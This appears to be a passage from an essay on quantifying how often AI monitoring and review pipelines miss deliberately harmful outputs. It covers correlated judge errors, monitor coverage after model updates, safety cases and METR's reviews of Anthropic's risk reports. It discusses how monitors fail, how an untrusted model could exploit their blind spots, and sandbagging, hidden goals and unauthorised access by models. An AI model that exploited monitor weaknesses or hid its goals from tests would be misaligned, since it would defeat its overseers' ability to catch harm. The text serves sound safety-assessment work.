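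These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they cannot be used as ρ in the formula. A monitor either flags an output or doesn't, so two monitors that miss the same harmful output always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after removing the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The team also had nine models judge free-text answers without access to the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (the average correlation was 0.84), and a weaker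 link remained after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

The trend is partly reassuring for trusted monitoring, because a weak monitor probably shares fewer mistakes with a strong untrusted model than a second copy of that model would. This advantage may shrink if the developer replaces the monitor with a more capable one.

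An obvious remedy is to take the second checker from another model family, and Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge fixed true-or-false claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. For the comparison of families they used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer:

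| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both types of probe, but it barely changed the rate of joint errors, which rose slightly with one type. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors. The rest is p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy, so a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The choice of family looks unimportant beside that range, and a developer would do better to measure what two particular monitors miss together. Errors in the models'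 written answers were about as correlated as errors in the probes' readings. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the written answers to accept claims as often as the first type of probe did, two models accepted the same 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the same arithmetic that shrinks a test with several outputs per task, the nine votes were worth

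9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Difficulty, judged by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli also found about two effective votes in a task where models chose the better of two answers.

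Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much the same with recent models in a set-up closer to two-stage monitoring. A cheap classifier first judges whether a piece of work meets a criterion, and a language model takes over when the classifier is unsure. When the researchers had language models judge the cases on which one classifier had been most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. The best two-stage arrangement was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the agreement may come from mistaken human labels, which would make every judge look wrong at once.

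### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities implement the same specification, for a simplified missile-launch decision, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

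Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from several agents, in all three languages, contained the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle around them, and the two circles sometimes differ.

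Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better ones could outvote it. Voting does not correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three or five programs across 224 programming problems and twelve models. The groups achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had reviewed the older research in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that using different versions clearly increases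 reliability somewhat, but that it is hard to establish how reliable any particular combination is.

All these studies of language models concern unintentional mistakes. They apply fairly directly to a pair of checkers, such as a monitor and a grader, because both can overlook harm by accident. They apply less directly to the untrusted model and its monitor. A deliberately harmful output is not a mistake by the model, so the monitor can miss it even if the two share no gaps in knowledge. A model that could predict the monitor's weaknesses might exploit them, which would create a stronger dependence than any of these studies measured.

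### The driving-simulator study

*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) calls a system asymmetric when one part does the work and another looks for its errors. An assessor might test the two parts separately. For a self-driving car with an emergency-braking system, this would mean multiplying the rate at which the driving software gets into dangerous situations by the share of those situations that the brake fails to resolve. The manufacturer could then update the driving software and remeasure only the first number, but only if the second stayed fixed.

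Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's effectiveness stays fixed as the system it monitors is trained. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The safety monitor, which was the same for all five, was a program without machine learning that detected obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the brakes.

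Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor running, so that it faced exactly the same danger, and let it brake in the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, which corresponds to 1 − m.

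Training made the driver safer, though not steadily, since the third version was worse than the second. The clearest comparison is between the second version and the fifth, the two safest. Crash rates are per kilometre:

| Traffic | Crashes without the monitor, 2nd → 5th version | Coverage | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
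| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every kind of traffic, the fifth version crashed less often than the second when driving alone but more often when driving with the monitor. With twice the usual number of vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the dangers the monitor used to resolve, so a larger share of the remaining dangers were ones the monitor could not handle.

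Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the car with the fifth version and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Someone who had measured coverage with the second version and assumed that it still held would have calculated 0.107, which is 39% too low. The monitor was still worth having, because every version crashed less with it than without it. (The set-up guaranteed that it could do no harm, since it could brake only when a crash was about to happen.)

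Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. Their simulated car was extremely dangerous by real standards and improved very quickly, and they trained only one series of drivers, so their numbers should not be applied to real cars, let alone to AI monitoring. The study does rule out a safety argument that assumes the old coverage still holds.

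### Re-estimating after a model update

Language models show a similar result. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check all the solutions without seeing the right answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The checker and the stronger model come from the same family, which may account for some of the difference, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models more often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

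A miss rate therefore applies only to one pairing of untrusted model and monitor. In the worked example, the untrusted model produces five harmful outputs a month and the slip rate is 18.8%, so an average of 0.94 a month get through. Suppose a new version produces only four a month, but they are subtler and the monitor misses 25% of them. The slip rate rises to 35.9%, and an average of 1.44 a month get through. A developer who reused the old miss rate would calculate 0.75 and report an improvement.

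A change of monitor is easier to handle because the developer can have the new monitor score the 200 stored outputs. After a change of untrusted model, those outputs no longer represent what the model can produce, so the testers have to write new ones with the new model's help. In both cases, the developer also has to recheck the reviewer catch rate, because a new monitor sends the reviewers a different selection of outputs, and a new untrusted model may produce outputs that are harder for people to catch as well.

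A smaller test can show whether the old estimate is badly out of date. If the monitor's true miss rate is still 5%, it will miss ten or more of 100 new outputs only about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 15%, it will do so about 94% of the time. Ten or more misses would be a reasonable trigger for a full test. But a rise to 8% would usually go undetected, so fewer than ten misses do not justify keeping the old figure indefinitely.

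### Testing the stages together

The most reliable way to allow for dependence between stages is to run harmful outputs through the whole system and count how many it stops. Testers insert these outputs where the untrusted model's own would enter, and the outputs then go through the usual routing, monitor, filters and review queue. Reviewers see the monitor's score and any explanation it gives, as usual. The count includes every interaction between the stages, so there is no need to multiply their separate rates. Testing a single component, as Anthropic did in the work described in its April report, cannot reveal those interactions. The developer should also log where each harmful output got through, because the total does not show which stage to improve.

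Terrosi and colleagues call joint tests much more onerous than testing the parts separately. Suppose a developer wants to show that a monitor and a second checker together miss no more than 0.1% of harmful outputs. By the rule of three, a joint test takes about 3,000 harmful outputs without a single joint miss, and the developer would have to repeat it after every update. If the developer could assume that the two checkers miss outputs independently, it would be enough to show that each misses no more than about 3.2%, which takes roughly 95 harmful outputs each, with no misses. The assumption saves more than nine-tenths of the work, so developers have a strong incentive to make it.

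A small joint test of two checkers that run side by side can at least expose strong dependence between them. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If the checkers miss F₁ and F₂ of T outputs, the expected number of shared misses is F₁F₂/T, which is one for 10 and 20 misses among 200 outputs. Five shared misses would be more than four standard deviations above that, and the joint miss rate would be 2.5%, with an exact interval from 0.8% to 5.7%. Finding no shared misses would prove much less, because the joint rate could still be 1.5%, three times the rate expected under independence. The misses that do not overlap are also worth reading, because Nogueira and colleagues found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

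Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without knowing which outputs are harmful. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, a result called a double contradiction, they must share an error. For example, a developer could ask two monitors whether a code change disables any security check and, separately, whether it leaves all of them in place. The number of double contradictions gives a lower limit on the number of shared errors. In the study, double contradictions made up 30% to 78% of the joint errors in the models' written answers on three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and at least one rejected the true one. A trusted monitor that judges a harmful change to be safe would usually make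 this second kind of mistake, so a low count of double contradictions is not evidence that the models' errors are independent.

### Worst-case bounds

A developer that has only separate tests of each stage can still limit the slip rate without assuming independence. When every stage has to work for the system to stop a harmful output, the slip rate cannot exceed the sum of the stages' failure rates. In the worked example, 5% of harmful outputs go unmonitored, the monitor misses 5%, and reviewers fail to recognise 12% when they see all 200, so the slip rate is at most 22%. Assuming independence gave 20.6%, only 1.4 percentage points lower. Random error matters more here, because using the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, about 9% for the monitor and 17% for the reviewers, raises the sum to 31%.

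The bound is much less useful for a second checker. In the worst case, two checkers with miss rates of 10% and 5% together miss 5%, so the developer can claim no benefit from the weaker one. To claim a benefit, the developer has to measure how often both miss the same output. It would not be safe to use an average correlation from published studies instead, because joint errors in the study by Gorbett and colleagues ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

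Neither bound holds after the untrusted model changes, because both assume the separate miss rates are known. For the fifth version of the simulated driver, the only limit that would have held without a new test was its crash rate with no monitor. That rate averaged 0.42 per kilometre, more than twice the 0.174 that Terrosi and colleagues measured with the monitor running.

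## Putting the errors into a safety case

The safety case has to address both the slip rate that these steps produce and the many reasons to doubt it. The next table lists the errors in the order they arise. "More data" means more test outputs of the same kind, produced in the same way.

| Error | Usual direction | Does more data reduce it? | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some outputs never reach the monitor | Optimistic | No | Compare the monitor's log with an independent count for each route |
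| Late detection counts as prevention | Optimistic | No | Count only outputs stopped before they take effect |
| Test tasks or surroundings differ from deployment | Mostly optimistic | No | Insert harmful outputs into recent real jobs |
| The untrusted model recognises the test | Either | No | Run the test with and without a line stating its purpose |
| The test does not bring out the model's full ability | Optimistic | No | Plot the miss rate against effort, and fine-tune the model |
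| Testers have help that the model would lack | Pessimistic | No | Run the test with and without the help |
| The developer reports the worst of several approaches | Pessimistic | Yes, with more tries per approach | Retest the worst approaches on new outputs |
| Nobody tried the most effective approach | Optimistic | No | Have a second team search separately |
| Some test outputs have the wrong label | Either | No | Recheck all the misses and a sample of the catches |
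| An AI grader makes mistakes in an audit | Pessimistic when harm is rare | No | Have people read what the grader calls harmful |
| Reviewers do better in the test than in their queue | Optimistic | No | Plant known harmful and harmless outputs in the queue |
| The test contains few misses | Either | Yes | Calculate an exact confidence interval |
| Test outputs share tasks or testers | Either, with an interval that is too narrow | Only with new tasks and testers | Calculate clustered standard errors |
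| The developer tunes the threshold on the test outputs | Optimistic | Yes | Measure the miss rate on outputs nobody has used |
| Scores drift after the test | Either | No | Retest when the traffic or the monitor changes |
| Harm is too rare to appear in the test | Optimistic | Only with impractically large samples | Calculate the lowest rate the test could detect |
| Two checkers miss the same outputs | Optimistic | No | Send harmful outputs through both and count shared misses |
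| The developer reuses a miss rate after a model update | Mostly optimistic | No | Retest with the new model's help |

More data helps with only five of the 18 errors. Ten of the 18 are usually optimistic and three are usually pessimistic, so a developer should not expect them to cancel out. These counts don't show the size of each error, which depends on the system.

### The example corrected

The first estimate in the worked example was 14.5%, with c = 1, m = 0.05 and r = 0.90. A more cautious estimate uses a monitored share of 0.95, the upper end of the confidence interval for the miss rate (0.09), and the catch rate of the radiologists who read mammograms during their normal work (0.70):

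s = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.09) × 0.70 ≈ 0.395

The slip rate is now about 39%. If the untrusted model makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 54% to 92%. Changing one input at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| Change to the first estimate | Slip rate | Chance that at least one of five gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 54% |
| c falls from 1 to 0.95 | 18.8% | 65% |
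| m rises from 0.05 to 0.09 | 18.1% | 63% |
| r falls from 0.90 to 0.70 | 33.5% | 87% |
| All three | 39.5% | 92% |

The reviewer catch rate matters most by far. Correcting it alone raises the estimated slip rate by 19 points, out of a total increase of 25. Even if the developer tested the monitor enough to know that its miss rate was exactly 5%, the corrected slip rate would fall only from 39.5% to 36.8%. The developer would do better to spend its next month planting known outputs in the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

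Nearly all these inputs are invented, including the 200 test outputs, the 10 misses, the monitored share and the five attempts. The 9% is calculated from the invented counts with a standard formula. Only the 0.70 was measured, and the people measured were doing a different job. The result is therefore not a forecast for any real system, and even the ranking of the inputs could change. For example, if the untrusted model could write outputs that the monitor misses 40% of the time, the miss rate would matter more than the reviewers.

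The chance that the system stops at least one of the five attempts falls only slightly, from 99.99% to 99.0%. But this again assumes that the attempts are independent and do not all come from one job on an unmonitored route.

### Stacking and simulation

The corrected estimate uses a statistical limit for m but single guesses for c and r. A developer could instead give each input a range and calculate the slip rate from the worst end of every range, which is called stacking. Suppose the developer believes that c is between 0.90 and 1 and that r is between 0.70 and 0.90. With m at 0.09, the stacked slip rate is 42.7%.

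Stacking is often criticized as too pessimistic, because the three inputs are unlikely to be at their worst together. To account for this, the developer can run a simulation that draws a random value for each input, calculates the slip rate, and repeats this many thousands of times. If every value of c and r within its range is equally likely, and m follows the Bayesian distribution for 10 misses in 200, the slip rate averages 28%. Nine in ten results fall between 19% and 37%, and almost none reach 42.7%.

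The objection gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an estimate multiplies ten factors, each of which could be too low by a factor of 1.2. Stacking raises the result by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the ten errors were independent and typically of that size, they would combine to a factor of about 1.8.

However, the simulation's accuracy depends on the ranges the developer chooses. If the developer lowers the bottom of the range for r from 0.70 to 0.50, the 95th percentile of the slip rate rises from 37% to 53%, well above the stacked figure for the original ranges. Most of the errors in the table are also biases, which do not average out over time even if the simulation draws random values for them. If the reviewers are overworked, for example, r is low every month.

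The inputs may also tend to be unfavorable together, because harmful outputs subtle enough to get past the monitor may also be hard for reviewers to catch. If all three inputs were perfectly correlated in this way, the 95th percentile in the first simulation would be about 41%, close to the stacked result. A developer who simulates the inputs as independent has to justify that assumption.

Stacking needs no such assumption. Suppose each of the three limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The slip rate can exceed the stacked figure only if at least one limit is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 7.5%, however the errors are related. The stacked figure is then an upper limit with at least 92.5% confidence. This holds only if the limits are sound, and the ones for c and r in this example are guesses.

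In the example, stacking gives an estimate about six percentage points more pessimistic than the top of the simulated range. That extra caution seems reasonable when an optimistic error could lead to the deployment of a dangerous model. When the two methods' results differ widely, it is usually best to measure the input that has the widest range, or to test the whole system together.

### How low a rate testing can establish

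Some aircraft systems are allowed less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish such a low rate for software.

Their reasoning can be applied to a monitor. Suppose that an assessor begins with no opinion, treating every miss rate as equally likely, and then sees the monitor catch all of n harmful outputs. The chance that it will also catch all of the next k is

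(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

When k equals n, this is about one half. After 200 catches in a row, the assessor should give even odds that the monitor will catch another 200, and only a 1% chance that it will catch another 20,000. Similarly, to give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor would need about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, and concluded that it could not make up for the missing testing. Only a strong belief held before the test could support the claim, which would then rest mainly on that belief.

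Developers of monitoring systems seldom need a slip rate as low as one in a billion, but even modest targets can be out of reach. If the untrusted model makes five attempts a month, the developer needs a slip rate below about 0.017% to be 99% sure that none of the year's 60 attempts gets through. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires around 18,000 harmful outputs to go through the whole system without a slip, a test that reviewers who miss three in ten would fail almost immediately. Writing that many outputs would take one tester about nine years at an hour each.

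### Starting from a partial belief

If the result depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, the assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of that belief. Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues developed the method for safety-critical software. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a new monitor's miss rate is at most 1%, and have no view on how the remaining 10% is spread across higher rates. The assessor then uses the complete set of beliefs that gives the worst result while still fitting this statement.

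Before any test, the worst case is that the miss rate is 1% with a probability of 90% and 100% with a probability of 10%. The expected miss rate is then

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.109

or 10.9%. Now suppose the monitor catches all of 200 harmful outputs. A monitor that misses everything could not have done this, so the worst remaining possibility is a miss rate slightly above 1%. The worst expected miss rate falls to about 1.02%. An assessor who had started by treating every rate as equally likely would get 0.5%.

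This large improvement assumes that the 200 outputs are like the ones the untrusted model would produce. Suppose the assessor's 10% doubt is about that assumption. The monitor could catch all the testers' outputs and miss all the model's, so the 200 catches don't reduce the doubt, and the worst expected miss rate stays at about 10% or more. More testing of the same kind wouldn't lower it. An estimate can therefore depend more on doubts about the argument than on the test result, so a safety case needs a way to track those doubts.

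### Recording doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes each doubt part of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks.

The developer breaks its main claim into smaller claims, each with an argument and evidence. Anyone who sees a possible flaw records it as a "defeater", a reason why a particular claim, argument or piece of evidence might fail. The developer then investigates. If it can't refute the defeater with evidence, it has to change the system or the safety case, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the people looking for defeaters come from outside the company and have the explicit goal of finding flaws, since developers tend to overlook problems in their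 own systems.

In the worked example, the main claim might be that fewer than one in five harmful outputs get past the system. One defeater is that reviewers may recognise far fewer than 90% of the harmful outputs they receive. If planted outputs show that the true rate is 70%, the defeater holds and the claim is false even if m = 0.05. The developer must then improve its reviewing or make a weaker claim.

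A real safety case would have many defeaters, and the developer would have to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how much a defeater would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. By these criteria, the doubt about reviewers should rank near the top in the example, because it has a large effect, research on rare targets makes it plausible, and planting outputs takes fairly little work. Sandbagging could have as large an effect, but it is much harder to investigate.

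### Whether confidence can be a number

The slip rate and the developer's confidence in the argument for it are two different probabilities. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the next one. That 95% describes the forecaster's record and is separate from any probability in the forecast.

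They tried two ways of calculating confidence in a small, seven-component part of the cyberattack case. The first adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%, and the second multiplies the confidences. To reach 95% overall, both methods required about 99.3% confidence in every component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9% and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, the overall figure would be 65% by addition and 70% by multiplication. A complete safety case has many more components.

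Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Their result applies to an argument whose components are independent and all necessary. Several different arguments for the same claim might do better, provided they don't share the same mistakes.

A developer can also increase its confidence by making a weaker claim. In the first simulation above, the slip rate is below 20% in about 9% of runs and below 40% in more than 99%. But the 99% figure depends mostly on the range for r, which nobody had measured. When that range extends down to 0.50, the slip rate is below 40% in only 58% of runs.

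Supporters of numerical confidence argue that it helps developers compare arguments and decide when they have done enough work. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to defend but thought that trying to produce them could improve the safety case. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for quantifying confidence and showed that they can give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

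The main difficulty is the lack of a track record. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened, but nobody knows how often AI safety claims made with "95% confidence" turn out to be true. Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them over several rounds. This would be easier to repeat than a discussion among people, but the models could all make the same error.

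Other industries partly avoid the problem with standards that set how much safety work each level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for electronics in cars. No such standard exists for frontier AI. For now, numerical confidence seems useful for ranking doubts but too fragile to base a decision on. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer who wants to claim a probability should include it in the argument and justify it explicitly. A safety case could do this with the slip rate.

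### Criticism from safety engineers

AI companies now use safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry adopted in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries adopted them after their own major accidents.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that most AI safety cases try to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A developer who took this approach to monitoring would not open a new route until the monitor was connected to it. Anthropic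 instead found the monitoring gap on its human-feedback platforms months later.

The paper also criticises a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence without an argument connecting the two. A monitoring case would have the same fault if it presented a 5% miss rate in a test as proof of a 5% miss rate in deployment.

Habli and colleagues want safety cases to cover the whole system in which people use a model, including the organisation around it. They note that people may be unable to oversee an AI system if they don't feel safe disagreeing with its decisions. A reviewer whose colleagues complain about every blocked output may well approve doubtful ones, and testing the monitor on its own would not reveal this.

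This advice is harder to apply to AI because engineers understand why metal cracks much better than anyone understands why a model might become deliberately harmful. Developers can't yet point to design decisions that rule this out, so AI safety cases will probably have to rely more on testing than aircraft safety cases do. But decisions about routes, logging, permissions and reviewers' workloads are ordinary engineering, and developers could document them from the start.

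Safety cases can also fail in the industries that developed them. Engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision already made "paper safety". Habli and colleagues cite a review that highlighted this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and write that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Putting an estimate into a safety case does not by itself make it more reliable. Much depends on whether someone with enough information tries to find fault with it.

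### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low while finding weaknesses in the evidence.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such pressure would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR's final review still listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. METR recommended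 testing how well Anthropic's monitors detect known incidents and models deliberately trained to misbehave.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with this rating, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR's main concern was that evaluation awareness might have distorted the tests for harmful goals. METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding such goals from the tests.

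Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Both its sabotage report and its broader February risk report relied on this survey. The sabotage report said that none of the 16 believed the model could do this. But in their first answers, three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

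While preparing the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's reviewers learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one because it thought the person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

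The survey also offered no answer lower than "below 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%". Employees were also told in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

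Anthropic followed up only with survey respondents whose answers suggested a higher risk, so the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise. The survey was about a model's abilities, but rechecking only a monitor's misses creates the same kind of bias. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original version. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. This record of public use is reasonable evidence about an ability many users would notice, but much weaker evidence about rare harm that a model tries to hide. It is also unavailable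 when a developer decides whether to start using a new model.

The most recent review of this kind, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check METR's judgement only to a limited extent. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. An outside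 review is more useful when the reviewer can both see unpublished evidence and publish the reasons for its conclusions, but these reviews show that this can be difficult to achieve.

### What a judge should ask for

Anyone judging a monitoring safety case, such as a regulator, an outside reviewer or a company's board, should first ask for predictions registered in advance. The developer could predict, for example, that the monitor will miss between 3% and 9% of the outputs written by a new team of testers, and state what it will do if the miss rate is higher. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic for more advance predictions, and in 2026 it asked for falsifiable claims about its model's abilities. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the value of this, because nobody could later overlook how far off the one for calculator hacking was.

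A judge also needs raw counts, because "the monitor catches 95%" could describe 19 outputs out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000. The developer should state how many outputs it tested, how many tasks and testers they came from, how many it excluded, and which labels or answers changed after a second look. The judge can then recalculate the confidence interval and check whether the changes all went in one direction. In Anthropic's survey, readers would have learned much more from the original split of 11, three and two than from "0 of 16".

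The safety case should list the conditions under which the estimate no longer applies. In the worked example, these could include a new untrusted model, a new route for its outputs, a monitored share below 0.95, or ten or more misses in a batch of 100 new test outputs. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is a partial precedent, as it says that its argument from experience with earlier models works only if a recent model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and showed no significant warning signs. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because a company with weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Someone has to be responsible for checking the conditions and withdrawing the estimate when it no longer applies.

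Finally, the judge should compare earlier estimates with what happened later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search that missed a case. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three cases of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

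Finding all four cases again is some evidence that the larger search works. But a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16, and the designers of the larger search already knew what the four looked like.
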